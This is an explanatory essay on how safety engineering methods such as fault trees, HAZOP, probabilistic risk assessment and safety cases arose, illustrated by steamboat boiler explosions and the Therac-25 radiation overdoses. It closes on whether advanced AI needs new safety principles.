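# When new technologies forced safety engineering to invent new methods, and what this implies for advanced AI

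## The methods safety engineers had by the 1970s

Safety engineering means designing and running technical systems so that they do not kill people, destroy property or poison their surroundings. Most of its defined procedures date from the decades after the Second World War. In her *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes how civil aviation, nuclear power, the chemical industry and the US military developed quite different methods in parallel, mostly because they faced different problems. Airliner designs change slowly, so manufacturers can learn from each crash and correct the next aircraft, whereas the builders of a nuclear missile cannot wait for a first accident to find out what to fix.

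Leveson's *Engineering a Safer and More Secure World* uses a US military standard's definition of an accident: an undesired and unplanned event that results in a loss. The loss may be death, injury, damaged property, pollution or a failed mission. A hazard is a state of a system that, under some conditions, leads to harm. In a chemical plant, for example, a runaway reaction is a hazard, and the explosion that may follow is an accident (Leveson, *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, 2026). Engineers usually focus on the hazard because it lies inside the system they control, while the other conditions, such as the wind direction or who is standing nearby, often do not. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply, so that a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a thousand lives counts the same as the certain loss of one.

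### Five methods and the technologies behind them

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) was developed for military equipment, whose increasingly complicated electronics kept breaking down. The analyst lists the parts of a system, writes down each way a part can fail (a valve can stick open, stick shut or leak) and works out how that failure would affect the rest of the system. FMEA is usually dated to 1949, though Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, found that writers disagree about the year and the inventor. In the version set out in the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis*, the analyst also ranks failures by severity and identifies single failure points, which are parts whose failure alone would make the system fail. FMEA covers individual parts thoroughly but combinations of failures poorly, because the analyst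 normally considers one failure at a time.

Missiles made it urgent to analyze how failures combine. Four of the US Air Force's 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos during tests within 18 months of entering service, according to Leveson's white paper. Repairing the design would have cost so much that the Air Force retired the system and hurried its successor, Minuteman, into service. The Air Force wanted to know how likely a Minuteman missile was to launch by accident. H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Telephone Laboratories developed fault tree analysis to answer this, according to a history by Ericson (1999). A fault tree is a diagram that starts from an accident and traces it back to the combinations of events that could cause it. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, written in 1963 for a later version of Minuteman, reprints Bell's teaching example, a domestic water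 heater. The tank bursts (F) if the relief valve fails to open (A) and the burner stays on. The burner stays on if the thermometer fails (B), the controller fails (C), or the gas valve sticks open (D). In the algebra of true and false statements, this is F = A(B + C + D), where multiplication means "and" and addition means "or". If each of the four failures had a probability of 1 in 1,000, and none made another more likely, the probability of the tank bursting would be about 0.001 × 0.003, or 3 in a million.

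A chemical plant can go wrong without a major breakage if conditions drift, such as when there is too much heat, too little flow, or a liquid running backwards. Engineers use the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) to look for such drifts on paper. It began at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) in Britain in the early 1960s, when a production manager named Ken Gee took a technique the company used for questioning management decisions and applied it to the design of a new phenol plant, according to *Trevor Kletz* in The Chemical Engineer. A team of three met three days a week for four months, according to *Safety first* (2016), a history from the Society of Chemical Industry. A HAZOP team takes each part of the design, states what it should do, and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "less". For "no flow" in a cooling pipe, the team asks what could stop the water and what would happen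 next. The method does not produce probabilities, and its results depend on the team's judgment. ICI's tutors first taught it to outsiders in 1974, shortly after the Flixborough chemical plant disaster in England, and the first course was full.

A severe nuclear reactor accident would do too much harm for engineers to wait for one and learn from it. In 1957 a study for the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) estimated that one could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. The AEC's only estimate of the likelihood came from a poll of experts, who put it at about one in a million per reactor per year. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes the long effort to replace that guess with something firmer. In 1967 F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear expert, proposed plotting the probability of each possible accident against the radioactivity it would release,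 with a limit that no reactor should cross. He required large accidents to be disproportionately rare, rather than simply multiplying probability by release, because he believed the public minds one big accident more than many small ones. From 1972 Norman Rasmussen of MIT led the first full probabilistic risk assessment. His team built fault trees for the chains of failures that could lead to a release, filled them with failure data, estimated how the radioactivity would spread and whom it would harm, and added up the results. Critics attacked the report harshly when it came out in 1975, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly rejected it in 1979. The meltdown at Three Mile Island that year restored its reputation, because the study had identified key weaknesses that led to the accident.

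British nuclear regulators adopted the safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The operator makes the argument, and the regulator examines it. A fire at the Windscale plutonium works in 1957 led to Britain's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the formal introduction of the safety case to 1965, the year of a second Nuclear Installations Act. *Safety Cases*, a paper on the method's history and prospects, traces its roots to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. Today's licence conditions require an operator to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, according to guidance from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR).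 Safety cases complement the other methods, since a fault tree or a HAZOP can serve as evidence in one.

### Interlocks, redundancy and defense in depth

After finding a hazard, engineers must do something about it. Much of what they do relies on safety principles, which are general rules for making things safer that are not tied to a particular technology. One example is the interlock, a device that physically or logically prevents a dangerous action unless set conditions are met, such as a switch that cuts the power to a machine when someone opens its access door.

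Redundancy means having two or more parts do the same job, so that one can fail without harm. Consider a reactor with two shutdown channels, either of which can stop it. The accident at the top of the fault tree is "the reactor does not stop", and directly below it is a single "and" joining two events, the failure of channel 1 and the failure of channel 2. Suppose that each channel fails once in every 1,000 demands, and that the two are independent, meaning that the failure of one does not make the failure of the other any more likely. Then

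P(both fail) = 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

Two mediocre channels make one excellent system, and a third would bring the figure to one in a billion.

Multiplying the channels' failure rates is valid only if the channels fail independently. Suppose instead that one in ten of each channel's failures comes from a power supply that both channels share. The supply fails once in 10,000 demands and disables both channels, so the pair fails about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often as the multiplication predicted. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Boeing's plan warned that multiplying through branches with a shared part always gives too low an answer when an "and" joins them. It showed how to rewrite the algebra so that the shared part is counted once, but this works only for shared causes that the analyst has thought of.

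Around 1970, the reactor builder General Electric put the odds of a reactor failing to shut down when needed at less than one in 400 trillion. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the safety advisers of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), thought shutdown systems failed about once in a thousand demands. He had allowed for common causes of failure, such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect present in every copy of a part. A defect of that kind had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany. Wellock reports that Stephen Hanauer, a technical advisor at the AEC, told his superiors that General Electric was using "fake probabilities". Other experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put the odds of a shutdown failure between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

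Defense in depth extends redundancy from parts to whole layers of protection, preferably layers that work in different ways. For a reactor to harm the public, something must disturb the process, the protection system must fail to correct it, and the physical barriers must then fail. According to Leveson's white paper, the nuclear industry arrived at very low accident probabilities by treating these events as statistically independent, because they depend on different physical principles. In 1966, however, experts reviewing two large American reactors realized that a melted core might also break through the containment building, so the failure of one layer could destroy the next. Neglect can also weaken several layers at once. The pesticide plant at Bhopal in India, where a gas leak killed thousands in 1984, had many layers of protection, but poor maintenance, flawed design and economic pressure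 had undermined them, and the plant's refrigeration was switched off.

### What the methods take for granted

These tools differ, but they all rest on the assumption that accidents begin when a part breaks or a person makes a mistake. Under Boeing's ground rules, analysts started with the system "as designed, properly connected and properly operated" and looked for what could fail. The 1963 plan excluded human intervention from its definition of a fault. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, a later guide for aircraft designers, treated human error as another input, using numbers from flight simulators. HAZOP is broader, but it is also a search for departures from an intended design, so a mistake in the intention is easy to miss.

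In an accident at a chemical reactor in England, which Leveson retells in the white paper, every component worked as specified. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water, and the programmers had been told that if anything went wrong in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. The computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil just after it had added the catalyst, as it was starting to increase the cooling water. It sounded the alarm and kept the water flow low, and the reactor overheated and vented its contents into the air. A fault tree that included only component failures would not have covered this accident.

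The arithmetic also works only if failures are random, like light bulbs burning out. Bell's engineers assumed that a part in service fails at a constant rate λ, so the probability that it fails by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), or roughly λt when λt is small. In their example, a circuit that fails 250 times per billion hours has a 0.0075 probability of failing over 30,000 hours, so about 75 out of 10,000 such circuits would fail. The engineers cautioned that people tend to trust such figures and forget their "shaky foundations".

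Engineers usually estimate the rate λ from past operation. Boeing's aircraft guide recommends using the operating histories of similar systems with the same or similar components. A new technology has no such history. When the AEC tried in the mid-1960s to update its 1957 study, one contractor working from scant data could conclude only that a major accident was no more likely than one in 500 years of operation. A second estimate, which mixed data with judgment, ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion per reactor-year. The regulatory staff judged the estimates useless, and the AEC did not publish the update. Even a well-founded figure may be impossible to check, because confirming that a certain kind of accident happens once in ten million reactor-years would take generations of operation.

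Finally, people need time to react to a failure. In Bell's water heater, if the burner sticks on while the relief valve still works, water floods the basement, and the owner notices and turns off the gas. Boeing's plan assumed that a missile fault found and repaired in normal maintenance would stay dangerous for 48 hours. Bell's engineers calculated how much detection helps when an accident requires two parts to fail. If nobody can detect either failure, the failures can come in either order. If operators notice and repair one of the parts the moment it fails, the accident can happen only when that part fails second, which halves the probability. People also need a safe state to put the system in, and while operators can usually shut a reactor down, a pilot cannot switch off an aircraft in flight.

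Leveson argues that computers, growing complexity and the changed work of human operators have made this picture of accidents incomplete since the 1970s, and she expects artificial intelligence (AI) in process control to make the difficulties worse. Her alternative, STAMP, treats safety as a problem of control. Feakins and colleagues conclude that the lessons of established safety practice remain appropriate for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. They also conclude that the researchers who applied the safety case to AI left out much of what makes it work. Some engineers go further and say that advanced AI needs only the existing ideas, properly applied. Others say that those ideas fail for advanced AI and that engineers will have to invent new ones, as they did for missiles, chemical plants and reactors.

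## Principle, accident model and method: what would count as new

Whether a technology has forced safety engineers to invent something new depends on whether we count new general principles, new methods or new accident models. A method is a defined procedure, and an accident model is a theory of how accidents happen that guides engineers in what to look for. Bell's fault trees were a new method, but they relied on an old accident model, in which accidents start with broken parts. Redundancy, one of the principles engineers could use to make a dangerous combination of failures less likely, was also old.

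Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) argues that every hazard analysis technique rests on an accident model, and that this model can filter what investigators notice. Most models treat an accident as a chain of events, so the natural remedy is to remove one of the events or to design the system so that an accident would require several unlikely events to coincide.

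In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 on its way to Cali, Colombia, crashed after a pilot typed R into the navigation computer. The pilot wanted a radio beacon called Rozo, which the printed chart labeled R, but in the computer R was the code for a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned toward mountains. Leveson lists seven possible explanations for the wrong entry, including that the crew skipped its usual cross-check, the computer did not show that the chosen beacon wasn't the closest one, the airline had not warned its pilots about duplicate names, and there was no worldwide standard for navigation databases. All seven are plausible and each suggests a different repair, but an investigator who thinks of accidents as chains of errors can stop at the pilot's mistake.

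### Twenty-four principles in four groups

The most useful inventory of principles is *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008), which collects 24 principles from the safety engineering literature and sorts them into four groups.

- **Inherently safe design** removes a hazard instead of controlling it. An airship filled with a gas other than hydrogen cannot suffer a hydrogen fire, whereas an airship with hydrogen and good spark protection still can.
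- **Safety reserves** are strength or distance beyond the expected need. If engineers use a safety factor of 2 for a bridge, they design it to bear twice the heaviest load they expect it to carry.
- **Safe fail** means that a system stays safe when something in it fails. A dead man's handle stops a train when the driver falls asleep.
- **Procedural safeguards** are measures outside the core design, such as training, audits and posted warnings.

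Möller and Hansson argue that these practices make more sense once we distinguish risk from uncertainty. In decision theory, a person faces risk when the probabilities of the possible outcomes are known, as at a roulette table. A person faces uncertainty when the probabilities are unknown or too vague to use, as when choosing between two dinner parties (Hansson 2006, *Safe Design*). Uncertainty also includes outcomes that nobody has thought of.

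Safety factors show why the distinction matters. According to the standard account in structural engineering, they protect against heavier loads than expected, weaker materials than expected, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown kinds of failure, and human error. Engineers can often describe loads and materials with probabilities. The other three concern mistakes in the theory or in how people apply it, and Hansson doubts that a calculation could be adjusted for the possibility that it is wrong.

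A made-up example shows how much that possibility can matter. Suppose that engineers calculate a one-in-a-billion chance that a ship will sink. Suppose also that there is one chance in 1,000 that their calculation is badly wrong, and that in that case the ship has a one-in-100 chance of sinking. The overall probability is then about

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000,

which is ten thousand times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance of error. In practice nobody could supply a trustworthy number for that chance. Hansson imagines a ship so safe on paper that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life saved, and argues that a good engineer would fit them anyway. The *Titanic*'s builders divided its hull into sixteen watertight compartments, of which four could flood without danger. Believing the ship unsinkable, they provided lifeboats for only about half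 the people on board.

Some decision theorists reply that the distinction is unnecessary because probabilities can express every kind of uncertainty. Even if they are right, a principle that helps without well-founded probabilities is more useful for a new technology than for an old one, because a new technology has no operating history.

### Could a principle be new?

The list of safety principles is not settled. Möller, Hansson and colleagues (2018), in *Handbook of Safety Principles*, use five groups instead of four, and they count safety cases and quantitative risk analysis as principles, though both are closer to defined procedures than to general rules. Favarò and Saleh, in *Towards the development of the Observability-in-Depth Safety Principle for the Nuclear Industry*, propose an addition to address a weakness of defense in depth. When a plant has several layers of protection, one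 layer can fail while the others hold, and the operators may not notice. Favarò and Saleh propose that engineers make hazardous states visible in real time. Saleh, Marais and Favaro (2014), in *System Safety Principles*, include this "observability-in-depth" in their own list of general principles.

Observability-in-depth could be called a new principle, but it could also be called a sensible way of carrying out defense in depth, or a procedural safeguard, a category broad enough to include almost any instruction to staff. With categories this broad, the claim that a technology needs no new principles can become true by definition. A fairer test is whether engineers who conscientiously followed all the existing rules would still have left out what the proposed rule requires. Observability-in-depth might pass that test, since engineers can build every layer that defense in depth calls for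 without building any way to see whether the layers still work.

### Two readings of "no new safety principles"

The claim that advanced AI needs no new safety principles has two readings. The weak reading is that the general rules still hold, such as removing hazards, leaving a reserve and failing safely. The strong reading is that existing methods are enough if people carry them out properly. The strong reading implies the weak one, because nobody needs a new principle if existing methods are enough. The converse does not follow, because a rule can hold even when every known method for applying it fails.

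Machine learning offers a small example of a safety principle that carried over to a new technology, although the usual way of applying it did not work everywhere. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) applies each of the four groups of principles to machine learning. For safe fail, it uses the "reject option", in which a model that is not confident makes no prediction and a person decides instead. Programmers commonly trigger this option when an input lies close to the boundary between two categories, such as "tumor" and "no tumor". This works where the model has had many training examples. Where it has had few or none, the position of the boundary is largely guesswork, so an unfamiliar input can lie far from it and appear to be an easy case. The paper recommends always sending rare inputs to a person, which is possible only when there is time for a person to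 look.

A broader survey, *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021), gives a similarly mixed answer. It recommends familiar measures, such as thorough hazard assessment and limits on what a learned component may do, but concludes that conventional engineering safety standards do not apply directly to the design of learning algorithms. Both works support the weak reading and count against the strong one.

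The strong reading is also hard to test, because after almost any accident an investigator can find something that somebody failed to do properly. What matters is whether the accident would still have happened if people had followed the practice known at the time. Five questions help to settle this for a given technology:

1. What did the existing methods assume about how harm comes about?
2. Was that assumption false for the new technology?
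3. Did the people involved follow the practice already known?
4. What did engineers or regulators add, and was it a principle, an accident model or a method?
5. Did it work?

A case supports the strong reading if the old assumptions held and people ignored known practice, but counts against it if people followed known practice and the harm happened anyway. Only a new principle counts against the weak reading.

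### The test case of high-pressure steam

Steam boilers are a good test of these questions because their history is complete and historians have counted the deaths. Leveson compared boilers with software in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, a paper from the early 1990s reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). James Watt's engines ran on steam at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. Higher pressure could produce more power for less money, but Watt thought the danger of explosion was too great. His patent expired in 1800, and Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England soon built high-pressure engines. These engines were first widely used on steamboats, where their boilers often exploded.

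Engineers already knew the principle of relieving pressure before it became dangerous. They fitted boilers with safety valves to let out steam when the pressure rose too high, and with soft metal plugs meant to melt when the boiler grew too hot. In 1817 a panel appointed by Philadelphia's city council recommended two safety valves per boiler, one of them locked against tampering, and proposed testing boilers much as gunmakers tested barrels. It also suggested copying gunpowder makers, who built one weak wall or roof to direct the force of a blast. The state legislature ignored the recommendations, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*.

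The explosions continued. The US Commissioner of Patents counted 233 on steamboats between 1816 and 1848, which killed 2,562 people and injured 2,097. The historian Louis Hunter later estimated 3,270 deaths in the same period.

A boiler bursts when the pressure inside exceeds what its metal can bear. A safety valve limits the pressure but does not stop the metal from weakening. On steamboats on the western rivers, the pump that fed water to the boiler ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped whenever the boat stopped. Crews kept the fire burning at landings to save time, the water level fell, and the fire heated metal no longer covered by water until it lost strength. A valve set for sound metal then gave little protection. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) reports that most explosions happened at or near docks. River crews knew that low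 water and explosions went together, but they did not know why.

Several early theories of why boilers exploded were wrong. One was that water in an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen exploded. Another was that fresh water hitting a very hot boiler flashed into steam and burst it. From 1830 the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, investigated the explosions with money from the US Treasury, the first federal grant for scientific research. Its experimenters showed that water did not break down in this way, and that adding water to a boiler full of hot steam lowered the pressure. In a quarry outside the city, they slowly raised the pressure in a test boiler until it exploded, which disproved the belief that only a sudden surge in pressure could burst a boiler.

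The Institute also found a fault in the fusible plugs. Steam pressure could squeeze some of the metals out of the alloy, changing its composition and making the plug less reliable. Alexander Dallas Bache, the scientist in charge, proposed enclosing the alloy in a tube that would expose it to the heat but not the pressure. A crew with an older plug could therefore have done everything right and still had less protection than they thought.

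The designers had assumed that owners and operators would be careful and competent, but many crews were careless. Owners made more money when their engines worked harder, some crews disabled the safety devices, and some steamboat engineers served apprenticeships of only three months.

### What ended the explosions

Congress first regulated steamboats in 1838, after the boilers of the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. The law required owners to have their boilers inspected twice a year, but it set no inspection criteria and did not require a pressure test. The inspectors' pay was a $5 fee from the owner for each inspection, and many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent.

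In 1852 Congress passed a much stronger law that created a federal Steamboat Inspection Service. Its inspectors licensed engineers and pilots, and once a year they had to test each boiler with water at one and a half times its working pressure. The working pressure could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. Boats had to have safety valves, including one in a locked case, and an adequate supply of feed water. Boilermakers had to use iron plate stamped according to its quality.

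Figures from Langlois and colleagues imply that explosions per mile people traveled on the western rivers fell by about nine-tenths between 1825 and 1852, before the stronger law took effect. Explosions rose from 4 to 16 a year, but travel grew about fortyfold. They attribute the decline to better machinery, more concentrated ownership and the spread of knowledge about steam. Just before 1852, many boats installed a new pump that kept feeding the boiler while the boat was docked.

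Langlois and colleagues found no detectable effect from the 1838 law. After the 1852 law, the number of explosions dropped to 5 in 1853, and over the next eight years the rate averaged a little over a third of what the earlier trend predicted. The effect disappeared when they reran the analysis as if the law had started in 1850 or 1848, which makes it more likely that the law caused the drop. The numbers are small, however. They give most of the credit to the pressure test, but because the law changed several things at once, their data cannot separate the test's effect from that of the locked valves, the licensing or the new pumps.

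On the rivers, the boiler accident rate fell earlier than Leveson's account would suggest. She writes that engineers could reduce accident rates only once they understood how steam forms in a boiler, well after the middle of the century. The pressure test helps explain the earlier fall, since a boiler that holds one and a half times its working pressure has some reserve of strength whether or not anyone knows what might weaken it. Hansson describes using safety reserves this way, to protect against an imperfect theory. The reserve could not protect a boiler that ran low on water a week after the test, so crews also needed reliable pumps and some training.

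Better understanding did not guarantee a device that worked. Cadwallader Evans, Oliver's son, developed a "safety guard" that used a fusible alloy to warn the engineer of danger, and the Treasury Department had it on hundreds of steamboats by 1855. According to Bernhardt's *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (2008), it apparently worked badly. Steamboat engineers called the guards "intolerable nuisances", and their resistance had ended the device's use by the early 1860s.

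The boiler case is mixed on the five questions. The designers' assumptions about pressure and about operators were partly false. Engineers and regulators added a better account of why boilers burst, which is an accident model, and inspection, testing and licensing, which are methods. They added no new principle, since locked valves and proof tests had been proposed in 1817. That supports the weak reading. The strong reading has less support, because the fusible plugs and shaft-driven pumps could fail to protect a crew that used them as intended. But it is not entirely wrong, since 35 years passed between Philadelphia's proposals and a national law that enforced the most important of them.

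The 1852 law did not cover locomotives or factory boilers, and those went on exploding. Britain enforced high standards late in the nineteenth century, and in 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people there and 383 in the United States. These totals are not adjusted for the number of boilers in each country, but by then ignorance of steam can hardly explain the gap. American insurers and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, which drew up uniform boiler codes, helped bring similar standards to the boilers Congress had left out.

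## Software that harms without breaking: the Therac-25 radiation machine

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation, killed patients while all its parts were working, whereas a steam boiler explodes because its metal gives way. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six people, although hospitals had installed only eleven of the machines, five in the United States and six in Canada. No official body investigated the accidents as a whole, so *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs them from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

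### Two beams and a turntable

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company that also built nuclear reactors, made the Therac-25. AECL and a French partner had earlier produced the Therac-6 and the Therac-20 by adding a computer to older machines for convenience. Both machines could run without the computer and kept the industry's usual hardware interlocks. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer from the start and had a commercial version ready in late 1982. Because the computer could monitor the machine, AECL left out some of the earlier hardware protections.

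The Therac-25 treats tumors near the skin with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. In electron mode, magnets sweep a narrow electron beam from side to side to spread it to a safe strength. In X-ray mode, the electrons hit a target that gives off X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evens out the X-ray beam. The filter absorbs so much of the X-ray beam that the electron beam has to be about 100 times as strong as in electron mode.

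The equipment for each mode sits on a turntable that rotates it into the beam's path. In a third position, a mirror and an ordinary light show the operator where the beam will fall, and the beam should be off. The main hazard is that the beam comes on at X-ray strength when the turntable is not in the X-ray position. Machines of this type traditionally had electromechanical interlocks to prevent that. On the Therac-25, software moved the turntable, checked its position by reading three small switches, and determined whether the beam could come on.

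A typical treatment is about 200 rads, a rad being a unit of absorbed radiation. A dose of 500 rads to the whole body kills about half the people who receive it. The six patients received far more, though on small areas:

| Date | Hospital | Estimated dose (rads) | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000 | Never established |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Never established |
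| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | Never established |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Fast editing of the prescription |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 4,000–25,000 | Fast editing of the prescription |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Counter that returned to zero |

Both Tyler patients died of their overdoses. The second Yakima patient, who already had terminal cancer, died of complications related to his overdose. Rose's magazine article *FATAL DOSE* (1994) also blames the counter for the Hamilton accident and the first Yakima accident. Leveson and Turner report the same suspicion about Hamilton but conclude that nobody can now tell which errors caused the first three overdoses.

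### Eight seconds at the keyboard

In March 1986 an experienced operator in Tyler was entering a prescription for electron treatment when she typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, a common slip because most of her patients received X-ray treatment. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, and pressed the return key several times to keep the other values. AECL had added this shortcut after operators complained that entering a treatment took too long. The screen showed that the beam was ready, and she turned it on.

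The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the operator's manual did not explain. The display put the dose at 6 units of radiation out of the 202 she had requested. The machine often stopped for harmless reasons, and at another clinic it did so about 40 times on some days. She pressed "P" to proceed, as usual. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up from the table when the beam hit him again. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. Three weeks later she made the same correction for another patient, with the same result.

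The software ran several tasks at once, which shared information through common memory. The fault arose in this order:

1. The operator typed "x", and the software stored her choice in two adjacent bytes of memory. One task used the first byte to position the turntable, and another used the second to choose the beam settings.
2. The beam task looked up the settings for X-rays and began to set the machine's bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.
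3. The task was supposed to watch for corrections during those eight seconds. However, it checked for them only while a certain marker was on, and a mistake in the code switched the marker off after the first of several short delays.
4. The operator changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen before the eight seconds were up. The turntable moved to the electron position, but the beam settings stayed as they were.
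5. The software then checked whether she had finished entering data. It had recorded only that the cursor had reached the bottom line at some point, so it allowed the treatment to go ahead.

No part of the program compared the beam settings with the position of the turntable. The screen showed an electron treatment while the machine fired a beam of X-ray strength without the target or filter in its path. The radiation exceeded what the dose instruments could measure, so they showed the operator an underdose.

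Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two simultaneous activities finishes first. A slower typist would not have triggered it. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, worked with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained that the data had to be typed quickly.

### A counter that returned to zero

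A different part of the program caused the second Yakima accident. In January 1987 an operator put the turntable in the mirror position to check that the beam would fall in the right place. He then gave the "set" command, which should have moved the turntable to the treatment position.

While the machine was getting ready, the software ran a test routine several hundred times, and each pass added one to a counter. The software checked the turntable's position only if the counter was above zero. The counter was stored in one byte, which can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255, so adding one to 255 brought it back to zero. As a result, the software skipped the check on every 256th pass.

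The operator gave the command at exactly that moment. The beam came on at full strength with the mirror still in its path. When the machine paused, he pressed "P" and the beam came on again. AECL corrected the fault by setting the counter to a fixed value above zero on each pass instead of adding one.

In both cases the computer carried out its instructions exactly as written. Repairing the Tyler fault would not have fixed the counter, and replacing every part of the Yakima machine would have left the danger in place.

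### What the 1983 fault tree counted

AECL's engineers drew a fault tree for the Therac-25 in March 1983, more than two years before the first known overdose. According to Leveson and Turner, AECL's report made three assumptions about the computer. The first was that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and the analysis left out any that remained. The second was that software does not degrade through wear, fatigue or copying. The third was that computer errors come from faulty hardware and from random disturbances, such as a stray particle that changes a value in memory.

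The fault tree included the computer, but apparently only as hardware. AECL assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹, or one in 100 billion, to "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹, or one in 250 million, to "Computer selects wrong mode", without justifying either figure. The second event looks much like what happened in the two Tyler accidents, when the beam was set for one mode and the turntable for the other. Both accidents happened on the same machine within three weeks.

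The assumption that software does not wear out was true, and it helps explain how competent engineers arrived at such numbers. But a mistake in a program also stays there until somebody finds it. Engineers can put the failure rate of a processor or a switch into a fault tree, whereas a programming error has no such rate, because it is there from the beginning and produces the same result whenever the same inputs arrive with the same timing. The Yakima counter returned to zero on every 256th pass, and whether that hurt anyone depended on when an operator gave a command.

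Leveson's retrospective *The Therac-25* (2017) explains why treating reliability as safety had once worked. When machines were mainly electromechanical, engineers could test them almost exhaustively and remove the design errors before anyone used them. The remaining failures came from random wear, so a reliable machine was mostly a safe one. The Therac-25 was reliable in this sense. Leveson's *Medical Devices* (1995) points out that its software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and that AECL took this as evidence of safety.

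The same software positioned the turntable, checked it and controlled the beam, so one software mistake could defeat several protections together. Boeing had warned about this kind of common-cause failure in 1963, but AECL had excluded software mistakes from its analysis at the outset. Better failure data would not have corrected that omission.

### A repair that was supposed to make the machine 100,000 times safer

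In the Hamilton accident of July 1985, the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed "P", for proceed, four times before it shut down fully. AECL could not reproduce the malfunction, but it suspected one of the three switches that reported the turntable's position. Its engineers found that a single bad switch could give the computer an ambiguous reading. They changed the design so that the computer could still identify the position if any one switch failed, and added a software check that the turntable was moving when it should be.

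AECL then told hospitals that its analysis showed the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000. But in its report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), AECL admitted that it could not be sure what had caused the accident.

Leveson and Turner guess that the figure came from the failure probability of a switch, typically about one in 100,000. If an accident now also required a switch to fail, independently of its other causes, it would be 100,000 times less likely. That calculation might be right for accidents that begin with a bad switch, but it doesn't cover accidents that begin in the software.

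The figure also made the next accident harder to recognize. In December 1985 a patient at Yakima developed a striped burn on her hip after treatment on a machine that AECL had already modified. The staff looked for other explanations and even X-rayed her heating pad to check whether its wires matched the stripes. According to the physicist's report, they did not suspect an overdose, partly because AECL had told them about the improvement. When they wrote to AECL, it replied that neither a malfunction nor an operator's error could have caused the injury, and that there had apparently been no similar injuries. Leveson writes that in every software-related accident she had studied over 30 years, a probabilistic risk assessment had helped convince decision makers that the accident could not happen. This is one investigator's experience, and it leaves out the systems whose assessments proved sound.

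### The case that AECL neglected known practice

The best evidence of neglect comes from the older Therac-20, which contained the same error that killed the Tyler patients. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class of students started using it, sometimes three times a week. After the Tyler accidents, he found that the students' unusual ways of editing a prescription were triggering the fault. The fault had never hurt anyone there because independent circuits monitored the electron beam and kept it from turning on. *Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016) concludes that many of the accidents could have been avoided if the Therac-25 had kept such fuses.

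People outside AECL also recommended specific fixes. In September 1985 a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a potentiometer, a simple electrical sensor, to check the turntable's position independently of the computer. Canadian regulators asked for an independent interlock in November, and the clinic's lawyer repeated the request in January 1986. AECL installed none at the time. The regulators had also wanted a faulty dose rate to end the treatment, so that an operator could not simply press "P" to continue. AECL instead reduced the permitted retries from five to three. *Therac-25 Accidents* (2024), a medical physicist's account, lists the machine's failure to shut itself down permanently among the causes of the two deaths it describes.

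The position check might not have saved the Tyler patients. Their turntable was in the correct position for the electron treatment shown on the screen, but the beam was wrong. The check would have caught this only if it compared the turntable's position with the actual beam settings. It is much better suited to the second Yakima accident, where the turntable was in the wrong position. A circuit that cut off the beam when it became too strong would have limited the dose at both Tyler and Yakima. Physicists at Princess Margaret Hospital in Toronto came up with this idea independently and installed such a monitor before treating anyone with their Therac-25.

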